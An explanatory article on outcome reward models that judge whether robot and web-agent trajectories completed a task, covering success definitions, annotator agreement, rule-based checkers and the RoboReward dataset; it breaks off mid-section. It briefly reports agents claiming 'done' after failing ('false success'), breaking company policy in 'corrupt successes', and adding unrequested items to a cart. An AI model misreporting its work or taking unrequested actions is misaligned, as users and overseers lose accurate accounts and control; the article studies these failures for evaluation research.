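# Outcome reward models for agents: judging a trajectory by whether the task was done

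## Background: trajectories, rewards and the judge at the end

An outcome reward model is a machine learning model that takes the record of a finished attempt at a task and estimates whether the attempt succeeded. It returns one verdict for the whole attempt and does not grade individual steps. Researchers use these models to evaluate robots and software agents and to provide the signal for training them. The idea comes from work on school mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the answer key. It has since spread to agents that operate web browsers or move physical objects, where it can be hard to determine whether the task was done.

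An agent is a system that acts in an environment in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot arm in a kitchen or a language model that clicks through a website. At each step it receives an observation (a camera image, a screenshot) and chooses an action. The rule or model that makes the choice is its policy, written π. The full record of one attempt, with all its observations and actions, is a trajectory:

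τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, a_H, s_H)

Here s is what the agent observes, a is what it does, and H is the number of steps, called the horizon. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) pair a trajectory of this form with a task objective g in ordinary language, such as booking the cheapest flight on a given day. A judge is a function that takes g and τ and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The trajectory ends with an observation because the effect of the last action shows only in the observation that follows it.

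### A mug and a sink

A household robot has one arm, one camera and the instruction "put the mug in the sink". Five episodes show most of the difficulties in judging whether it did the task.

1. Clean success: the robot grasps the mug, carries it over, sets it down in the sink and withdraws its arm.
2. Knocked-out mug: the robot sets the mug down in the sink, but on the way back its arm catches the handle and flips the mug onto the counter.
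3. Empty grasp: the gripper closes on air beside the mug. The arm then travels to the sink, lowers and opens in a perfectly convincing delivery, while the mug stands where it always stood.
4. Broken plate: the mug ends up in the sink, and a plate that the arm swept off the counter lies in pieces on the floor.
5. Blocked sink: a heavy tray covers the sink from the start. The robot brings the mug over, finds no room and stops.

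The empty grasp is a failure, but a judge will recognize it only by watching the mug and ignoring the arm. The run in which the mug was knocked out met the goal for about two seconds. The instruction doesn't specify what counts as completing the task, so it is unclear whether the broken plate spoils the result. No policy could have succeeded with the sink blocked, but the mug still did not end up in the sink.

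### One number or one for each step

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. The policy makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that the actions behind high rewards become more likely. The quantity to raise is the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the basic update:

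Δθ ∝ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more likely, and Ψₜ is a score for how good the action was. In the simplest version Ψₜ is R(τ), the same number for every action in the attempt. Better versions use the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

An outcome reward is a single number R that the agent receives at the end for the whole trajectory. A process reward is a number for an intermediate step or state, so a trajectory has a series of them, r₁, r₂, …, r_H. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the outcome reward as the sum of the process rewards, R = r₁ + … + r_H. In its setup, process data includes the reward after every action, while outcome data includes the same actions but only the total reward.

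In the attempt where the mug was knocked out, R is 0, and that score applies equally to the good grasp and the careless withdrawal. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment. With one number per attempt, the learning algorithm can only do this by comparing many attempts. A process reward could add reward for the grasp and subtract it for the knock, if someone can judge what each step was worth.

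The distinction between outcome and process reward models is partly a matter of convention. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats an outcome reward model as a trivial process reward model whose only step is the entire trajectory. Some papers also use "process reward" for a single score given after the work is over. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), on software engineering agents, describes a "process reward model" that reads the completed trajectory and returns one score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum over the criteria of a rubric. Rosset and colleagues also give each trajectory one "process reward", the points earned on a rubric divided by the points available, and report it next to a separate yes-or-no outcome. Both scores describe how well the agent worked. The number of scores per trajectory is still a safer guide than the name, because a single score at the end leaves the learner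 with the same credit assignment problem, whatever the score measures.

### Neighbouring kinds of judge

A rule-based check also judges at the end, using a fixed program. In a simulator, the program could read the mug's coordinates and return 1 if they lie inside the sink. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives unit tests for code and reference answers for math as the usual examples, and notes that such a check needs a specification or a correct answer to compare against. A real kitchen provides pictures but no coordinates, so an outcome reward model has to estimate success from the pictures, and it will sometimes be wrong about where the mug is. The program can also miss failures. If it reads only the mug's position, it will pass the trajectory with the broken plate.

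A process reward model scores each step, such as reaching the mug, closing the gripper or lifting. It can score an attempt that is still under way, and for the empty grasp it could mark exactly when the attempt went wrong.

A value function is easy to confuse with an outcome reward model, since both may output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a chance of success. The value V(s) is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from state s. With the mug in the gripper halfway to the sink, V might be 0.9 for a steady policy and 0.4 for one that tends to drop things. An outcome reward model judges whether a finished attempt put the mug in the sink, which does not depend on what any policy would do next. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the practical difference is in the training targets. An outcome reward model learns from fixed labels on finished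 attempts, while a value function usually learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, so its targets shift as the policy improves.

A preference model learns from pairs in which an annotator preferred attempt τ⁺ to attempt τ⁻, usually with the loss −log σ(R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and no particular score means "done". Given the empty grasp and the knocked-out mug, a preference model will rank one above the other, although both attempts failed. Liu and colleagues still count preference-trained scorers of whole responses as outcome reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does not use the term for them, even when every pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer. The narrower usage is better for judging task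 completion, because two failed attempts should both be recorded as failures.

### The label and the model

The kind of label that people collect is a separate matter from the kind of model that they train on it. Jia and colleagues reserve the terms "outcome reward model" and "process reward model" for what is learned, and point out that neither requires labels of the matching kind. One can, for instance, fit a reward for each step so that the steps of every trajectory add up to its known total. That yields a step-level model from outcome labels alone. (Whether it takes more data to get there is a question for theory.)

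Another common way to label an intermediate step is to have a policy finish the task from that step many times and count how often it succeeds. Liu and colleagues warn that this label means something different from a human's judgement that the step was correct, since a correct step does not always improve the chances of a correct result.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model that writes out its reasoning about a trajectory, labels each step valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the true outcome and 0 if not, regardless of the step labels. Training on this reward still improves the step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a math solution, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2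 out of 100 after training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions.

The same method gained much less on agent trajectories. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models, and the best model reached 49.1%. The theoretical analysis by Fan and colleagues suggests why. They prove a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning must reveal about which steps were correct. The bound is lower when the outcome remains more uncertain even after the correctness of the steps is known. Little uncertainty remains in math, since a chain of valid steps nearly always ends in the right answer. More can remain in agent tasks, since a robot can take every step correctly and still fail because there is a tray on the sink.

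### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose the mug robot makes 100 attempts. A person who can see the whole kitchen labels each one, and an outcome reward model judges the same 100 from the camera recording. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Model says success | Model says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug really in the sink | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Mug not in the sink | 15 | 60 | 75 |
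| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The 15 failures that the model passed are false positives, and the empty grasp would be a typical one. The 5 successes that it rejected are false negatives. Precision is the share of the model's "successes" that are real, 20 of 35, or 57%. Recall is the share of real successes that the model passed, 20 of 25, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the model passed, 15 of 75, or 20%. People confuse this rate with the complement of precision, which is the share of the model's "successes" that are really failures, here 15 of 35, or 43%.

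The model and the person agree on 80 attempts out of 100. That sounds respectable until one notices that a model which always answered "failure" would agree on 75. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that two judges would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of saying "success":

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the table, pₑ = 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.575, so κ = 0.225 / 0.425, or about 0.53. The model that always outputs "failure" has κ = 0.

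Precision also depends on how often the robot succeeds. If the same judge, with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, scores a weaker policy that succeeds in 5 attempts out of 100, it passes 4 real successes and 19 failures, and its precision falls to 17%. Early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds, training on the attempts the judge passes therefore means training mostly on failures.

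### From math answers to acting agents

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built the first well-known judge of this type, which they called a "verifier". They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a language model to solve them. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions and marked each one correct or incorrect only by its final number. They then trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time, the system wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance roughly as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have.

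In that work, some solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning, so the training labels contained false positives. The verifier, the forerunner of today's outcome reward models, made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), which worked better than a single prediction at the end. Cobbe and colleagues describe it as a token-level value function.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, also on GSM8K. Without a reward model, a policy trained on final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 22.3% for one trained to imitate full human solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger. Human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained policy's solutions with correct final answers, compared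 with 11.4% for the imitation-trained policy.

Reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, even though they agreed with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that the result may be specific to math, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They think outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and in a footnote they extend the distinction between outcome and step-level feedback from reasoning steps to any sequence of actions.

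A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found instead that the process reward model did better. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they used the harder MATH problems and a GPT-4 base model, and paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps. Each judge then picked one of 1,860 solutions for every test problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the outcome reward model 72.4%, while a majority vote among the solutions was correct 69.6% of the time. However, the two training sets were not comparable, because the outcome set was about ten times larger and the step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that the researchers had selected for being convincing.

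A cleaner experiment used small models, with the large process reward model replacing the human labellers. Three sets of judges learned from the same solutions but with different labels: the large model's label for each step, its overall verdict on each solution, or a check of the final answer. Judges trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size. Those trained on overall verdicts also clearly outperformed those trained on final-answer checks, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

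Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two counts as "outcome supervision". They lean towards the large model's verdicts because they think MATH probably exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. Part of the apparent weakness of outcome rewards may therefore come from the check that produced the labels. In the kitchen example, the label could likewise come from the mug's final position or from a person who watched the whole episode.

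Success is even harder to check for agents that act in an environment. A math verifier receives the complete solution as text, but the decisive evidence for a web agent may be in one screenshot out of hundreds. The environment can also stop an agent that made no mistake. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall before it can add the item to the cart, which is the same kind of problem as the blocked sink. When they compared judges of web agents with human labels, one widely used judge had a false positive rate of at least 45% and another of at least 22%, while the rate for their own judge was close to zero.

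## What counts as completing a task

Whether a judge's verdict is correct depends on how success is defined, and the instruction "put the mug in the sink" doesn't specify a definition. Researchers have used four main definitions, based on the state at the end of the attempt, any state along the way, everything that happened during the attempt, or what a reasonable user would accept. To compare them, let φ(s) equal 1 if the mug is in the sink in state s, and 0 otherwise.

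### Four definitions

The simplest definition uses only the final state:

R = φ(s_H)

*RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control many robot arms, defines completion by the final state. A task of placing cubes on a grid is complete if every cube is on its cell at the end, however many cubes the arms dropped on the way. Drops count toward a separate failure rate, which includes any step that went wrong once, even if a later attempt completed it.

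This definition also needs a rule for when the attempt ends. The episode with the knocked-out mug is a success if the attempt ends when the gripper opens, but a failure if it ends after the arm has withdrawn. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, fixes the end point in advance and counts a success only if every condition on a yes-or-no list holds at that point.

A looser definition accepts the goal condition at any moment:

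R = maxₜ φ(sₜ)

*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of whether robots follow instructions, records a success when the required conditions hold during execution, including any required order of actions. Such a rule would count the knocked-out mug as a success if it were applied literally to the mug's position.

The choice between these two definitions can greatly change a success rate. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) includes 2,400 episodes in which a three-fingered robot tries to lift a cube to a target pose, within 2 cm and 22 degrees. The cube reached the pose at some point in 87% of the episodes and was there at the end in 66%. The paper counts an episode as a success only if the cube is at the target at the end, because a cube can pass through the target by accident but will seldom stay there by accident. It also reports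 how often the cube reached the target at any point, since an episode that ends badly may still contain a stretch worth learning from.

Some requirements leave no trace in any single state. In *FM-VLA* (2026), one task requires the robot to produce exactly one, two or three audible clicks and then open its gripper. Another requires it to find a block hidden under one of two cups, lifting each cup at most once. A photograph taken at the end can't distinguish two clicks from three. For tasks like these the definition has to cover the whole trajectory:

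R = φ(s_H) · c(τ)

Here c(τ) is 1 if the attempt broke no rule and 0 otherwise. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) specifies household tasks this way, with a goal and a set of process constraints. For instance, the robot must pull a drawer out and push it back without moving the cabinet.

Checking the whole trajectory can disqualify many apparent successes. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and mainly checks whether the agent reached the right end state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 read the full transcripts and check conditions such as whether the agent followed company policy and reported data accurately. Across the agents they tested, between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes were "corrupt successes", which broke at least one condition. These percentages depend on a strict standard, under which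 leaving a customer's question unanswered is enough to disqualify a run. They also depend on the judgment of GPT-5, which was one of the agents being tested.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes corrupt success from "false success", in which the agent claims to have finished but the benchmark records a failure. It would be a false success if the robot announced "done" after the empty grasp, while the broken plate is closer to corrupt success.

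Under the fourth definition, which Rosset and colleagues use for web agents, a task is complete if a reasonable user would consider it done. The table shows all four definitions applied to the mug episodes.

| Episode | Final state | Any moment | Whole trajectory | Reasonable user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Knocked-out mug | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
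| Empty grasp | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Broken plate | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Blocked sink | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The first two columns use only the mug's position. A longer final-state condition could also include the plate, since its pieces are still on the floor at the end. The third column assumes somebody wrote a rule against breaking things.

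The last two columns match here but would differ on other episodes. Under a rule like the one for the cups, a robot that fumbled the mug and picked it up again would fail, although few users would mind. Conversely, a user would object to a flooded kitchen even if no rule mentioned water.

None of the four definitions covers why the agent did the right thing. A robot that always grabs the red mug will succeed whenever someone asks for the red one. To detect this, Li and colleagues replayed each starting scene several times, naming a different target object each time. Ten trained policies chose correctly under every instruction in 3.9% of 1,000 scenes. A chooser that ignored the instruction would have done so in 16% of scenes, and an agent built on GPT-6 did so in 88%. A correct success label on one trajectory can therefore be weak evidence that the policy follows instructions.

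### Separating the outcome from the execution

Rosset and colleagues give each trajectory two labels. The outcome label is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the task was done, made from the point of view of the user who set it and is now examining the result. They assume that this user cares about the primary intent. Someone who wants a restaurant table will usually accept a different booking site, and a user will forgive a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not an added warranty they never asked for. Some cases remain unclear, such as whether an answer about where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place can omit the secondary venue in Mexico City.

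The other label is their "process reward", the rubric score for execution:

r_proc = Σ_{i∈A} earned pointsᵢ / Σ_{i∈A} maximum pointsᵢ

The set A contains only the criteria that apply. In one example, a user wants the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi, or a note that no flights are available. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the third criterion would have dropped out of both sums, and the first two would have given 9/9. When the score is converted to a yes or no, the cutoff is 0.8.

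The rubric penalizes each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but lost none on the next criterion because it did report Timberlake's net worth. The user still received a wrong answer, so the outcome is a failure.

An agent loses points only for mistakes it could have avoided. Rosset and colleagues list CAPTCHAs, login walls, discontinued products and sold-out dates as uncontrollable. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong product, inventing information, ignoring an available filter and giving up after one attempt. If an agent meets an uncontrollable obstacle, reports it clearly and does not try an alternative, it earns full execution credit, but the outcome is still a failure. If it finds another route and delivers a correct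 result, the outcome is a success. The robot at the blocked sink would probably lose some credit under these rules, because it stopped without telling anyone about the tray.

Unrequested side effects nearly always make the outcome a failure, but they reduce the execution score only in proportion to their seriousness. In one example, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. The broken plate would be an outcome failure with a fairly good execution score.

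In Rosset and colleagues' list of typical scenarios, the execution and outcome labels differ only when the environment blocks the agent. When their automated judge scored two agents on three web benchmarks, the share of runs that passed was 8 to 24 percentage points higher on execution than on outcome. The gap was widest for a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, where 63.5% of runs passed on execution and 39.9% on outcome. Blocked websites may not explain the whole gap. Because the cutoff for execution is 0.8, a run can lose up to a fifth of its points and still pass, even if those points were for the one thing the user needed.

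For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected expert labels for 1,302 web-agent trajectories and asked about side effects separately from success. An agent that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones can therefore count as successful, with a flag for the side effect, but it would almost certainly fail under the rules of Rosset and colleagues.

Standards for purchases differ in the opposite direction. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box, and the agent put it in the cart and stopped. They count this as a failure. Rosset and colleagues count stopping just before a payment as a success unless the user has given permission to pay. The settings may explain the difference, since the cereal was in a simulated shop and a mistaken order on a live website costs real money. Even so, a judge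 that learned one convention would make errors under the other.

### Graded scores

A single verdict at the end need not be a yes or no. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, score each robot episode on five levels according to its final state:

1. No success: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. Minimal progress: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
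3. Partial completion: there is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
4. Near completion: the result is in the right region and fits the intent, but misses one minor requirement.
5. Perfect completion: the result meets every requirement.

They chose this five-level scale partly because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one, and partly because policies in simulation trained faster with it than with a learned yes-or-no reward.

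This is still an outcome reward, since it comes once per episode, but it measures partial progress. *LIBERO-Industry* reports similar end-of-episode scores alongside its yes-or-no result. One is the share of target workpieces that the robot transferred. Another also falls when the robot displaces workpieces that were already in place, so it captures one type of side effect.

A graded score measures how far the world moved towards the goal, while an execution rubric measures how well the agent worked, so the two can give opposite results. The empty grasp gets a 1 on the five-level scale because the mug never moved. The blocked sink might get a 2 or a 3, depending on how much the grader values a mug held above a tray. On an execution rubric, a robot that reported the tray could get full marks. The broken plate gets a 5 on the scale if only the requirements in the instruction count.

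Averaging graded scores can favour the wrong policy. Suppose level 5 means the task was completed. One policy always reaches level 4. Another reaches level 5 in 60% of its attempts and level 1 in the rest, for an average of 3.4. Training on the average score would favour the first policy, even though it never completes the task. A yes-or-no reward would favour the second, but it would give the learner no credit for coming close.

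### How far people agree

Even with a fixed definition, people label the same trajectory differently. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator review a GPT-4o agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark, one part of their collection, and the two success labels matched in 89.3% of cases. They do not report Cohen's kappa, but it would be about 0.78 if both annotators passed about 42% of the runs, the success rate the experts found for this agent. Agreement may differ for the other agents and benchmarks. For the final labels, the annotators discussed ambiguous trajectories until they agreed.

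Agreement was lower in CUAVerifierBench, the test set that Rosset and colleagues built. Its external annotators practised on ten trajectories and then labelled 106 runs of a small web agent on live websites, with at least two people per run. Their outcome labels matched in 79.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.57. Their yes-or-no labels for execution matched less often, in 72.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.45.

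The annotators then saw the automated judge's verdict and reasoning and could revise their labels. Agreement on the outcome rose to 82.5%, but kappa fell to 0.53. Kappa can fall when agreement rises because it corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often each label occurs. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure. With more failures overall, two annotators would agree more often by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%.

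Many of these revisions corrected oversights. In one run, the task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had passed it because the agent set all the filters properly, even though a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. Two careful people could settle such cases by looking again, but that wouldn't tell them whether a missing secondary venue matters.

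However, the revised labels may not be closer to the truth. People may defer to a confident explanation, and kappa between the judge and the human labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after the annotators saw the judge's output. Labels from annotators who haven't seen the judge's verdict are a fairer test of the judge.

A second reviewer can also reject labels that the first annotators assigned. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 trajectories that the annotators of *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. The resulting figure of 0.27 is the share of positive labels that the expert rejected, or one minus precision, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate. Calculating a false positive rate would also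 require trajectories that the annotators had labelled as failures, and the review included none. The sample is also small, and a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 14% to 44%.

### When the test script is wrong

A rule-based check always gives the same answer for the same final state, but people write its rules and can't foresee every acceptable result. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, examined runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks with a test script for each task. They reviewed every run that the scripts had accepted and found no false positives. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected runs. One found 37 that were correct and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, which is 89.5% of the 38 that at least one of them had found. Counting those 34 as successes would raise the success rate of the agent, Claude Sonnet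 4.5, from 55.9% to about 65%.

Cui and colleagues give three causes, with an example of each:

- The script allowed for only one method. An agent changed the language of the Chrome browser to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script rejected the result.
- The list of valid outputs was too short. An agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others, but not that combination.
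- The task description was ambiguous. Asked to add a column to a table with columns A and B, an agent used column D, and the script checked only column C.

Not everyone would call the last run correct, since it left an empty column in the table.

In *AgentRewardBench*, the scripts and rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% against expert labels, so they rejected almost half of the trajectories that the experts judged successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. These errors changed the ranking of agents. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% and 25.6%) but a lower one under the expert labels (33.3% and 42.3%).

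Rules can also pass runs that should fail. In τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found contradictory reward signals and quirks of the simulated customer that produced accidental successes.

### What a reported accuracy means

Human disagreement limits how high a judge can score. Suppose that every trajectory has one true label and that each annotator gets it wrong independently with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

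agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 79.6% gives e ≈ 0.12, so a judge that never made a mistake would score only about 88% against a single annotator in CUAVerifierBench. At the 89.3% agreement in *AgentRewardBench*, it would score about 94%. A judge that scores higher has probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes or been lucky. Combining several annotators raises this limit, but only for errors they make independently. If two annotators both overlook the cheaper Porsche, they will agree, and a judge that notices it will be marked wrong.

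Differences in how success is defined also limit a judge's measured accuracy, and adding annotators won't remove that limit. If the expert's review of the 30 trajectories is representative, a judge that applied the guidelines of Rosset and colleagues perfectly would pass only 22 of every 30 successes in *AgentRewardBench*, for a measured recall of 73%. The entire shortfall would come from the difference in definition. An accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with particular people who applied a particular rule, and comparing two judges is informative only if both were scored against the same labels.

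## Outcome reward models for robots

Engineers often trained an image classifier to judge success on one task from one camera. When the camera moved, they had to label new episodes and retrain the classifier. Most current judges start from a vision-language model, which takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. Engineers hope the model's training on web data will help it judge tasks and scenes that nobody has labelled.

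### Success as a question about a video

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this idea in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They treated success detection as visual question answering, a format they called SuccessVQA. Their model, a 3-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Flamingo, receives a short clip and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the small gear?", and answers yes or no. For two of the three domains, human raters marked the moment of success in each training trajectory. Du and colleagues then cut the trajectories into clips of about seven seconds and labeled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task done.

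Judging a whole episode requires a rule for combining the answers. For the gear tasks, an episode counted as a success if the answer was "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last, which is close to the final-state definition. In a simulated household, where a task could be a behaviour such as hitting a candle with a pillow, an episode counted as a success if the answer was "yes" for any clip.

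The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes that a judge passes and the share of failures that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

The household training set had about 547,000 trajectories. Flamingo scored 83.4% on new episodes of known tasks, compared with 80.6% for a detector built for that environment and about 88% for humans. Its score fell to 59.3% on tasks with unfamiliar objects, actions or descriptions, where the specialised detector scored 49.9%.

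In the second domain, a real robot arm inserted and removed gears of three sizes. Under familiar conditions, specialised classifiers (one per task) scored 97% to 99%, and Flamingo scored 82% to 96%. With a camera behind the workspace instead, the classifiers fell to between 51% and 86% and Flamingo to between 76% and 91%, and Flamingo did better on five of the six tasks. Irrelevant objects in the scene lowered the classifiers' scores by 4 to 27 percentage points and Flamingo's by at most 4.5.

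The third domain was Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of activities such as washing dishes and gardening. Flamingo reached 99% on the training videos but only 62% on new ones.

Pretraining helped a lot when the camera was moved, but much less with new tasks. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo's accuracy was close to chance in the household domain and on Ego4D, so each domain still needed its own labels.

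### Turning successes into failures

A judge for many robots has to learn from failures on many robots, but public datasets contain few failures. Most recordings are demonstrations for policies to imitate, so nearly all of them show the task done properly. A judge trained only on successful recordings could label every training example correctly by always predicting "success".

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward's training set from two sources, Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers took at most 1,200 episodes from each of its component datasets and gave every one the top score of 5. RoboArena contains evaluations of robot policies, including real failures, with progress scores from human evaluators, but all of its episodes come from one type of robot.

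To create failures for the other robots, they kept each successful video and changed the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four instructions that the video would not fully satisfy, one for each score from 1 to 4, with each closer to success than the last.
3. A small text model, Qwen3 4B, writes the instructions.
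4. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores are inconsistent, and the pipeline then generates a new one.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and no progress if it was to clean the pot. Likewise, the clean success with the mug would be a complete failure if the instruction were "put the plate in the sink".

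The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. A clip that ends with the mug still in the gripper shows a task under way but not finished. GPT-5 mini checks these examples against the five-level rubric too, and only those whose score it confirms stay in the dataset.

This produced 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No task description appears in more than one set. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL to predict the score from the instruction and the video. They did not change the part of the model that processes images.

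These synthetic failures include nothing like the empty grasp, which is an important gap. In almost all of them the robot moves competently, because the video shows a successful demonstration of some task. Failures like the empty grasp can come only from RoboArena, which supplied 7,337 of the training episodes.

### Results on RoboRewardBench

The test set, called RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes. Lee and colleagues used it to compare 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the label:

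MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

An error of 1 means predictions are off by one level on average. The 8B model had the lowest error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, then GPT-5 at 0.811, the 4B model at 0.845 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.851. Before fine-tuning, the 8B and 4B models had errors of 0.892 and 1.032.

Errors varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The 8B model's error was 1.394 on a dataset of a two-armed robot handling towels, and GPT-5's ranged from about 0.28 to at least 1.37.

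GPT-5 mini's second place calls for some caution because the model also helped make the test. It described the videos, planned the false instructions and checked the scores. One person then reviewed each test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's explanation of why the score was right. That may have made reviewers more likely to accept the score, and may partly explain why GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.

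The researchers also retrained the 4B model with parts of the data removed:

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures cover too few situations and that synthetic failures are needed for generalisation. The last column makes this less certain, because training on synthetic failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Most of the benchmark's other failures were made by the same relabeling and clipping as the training data, so the large improvement on them partly shows that the model learned to recognise that kind of example. A better test would use real failures from many robots.

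### Training real robots with the scores

Lee and colleagues also used the 8B model as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real WidowX arm. The two tasks were moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The reward came once, at the end of each episode. They compared the model's reward with a yes-or-no reward from a person and with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about physical scenes. After 6,000 training steps, they tested each policy 20 times per task.

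| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the difference between RoboReward and the human reward could be due to chance on either task. Chance is a less likely explanation for RoboReward's advantage over Gemini on the monkey task, 10 successes to 2. RoboReward also ranked above Gemini on the benchmark, where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 0.906.

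Some of Gemini's mistakes were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped past the handle and the drawer stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still in the air above the towel. When asked to describe the failed drawer attempt, it named the objects correctly but said the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have assumed the contact that such a movement normally involves, an error that empty grasps make likely.

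### Using failures that nobody has scored

Robots produce many real failures in ordinary use, but it is hard to say how far each attempt got. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found a way to train on them without such scores. Their dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, and their model, based on the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, has three outputs:
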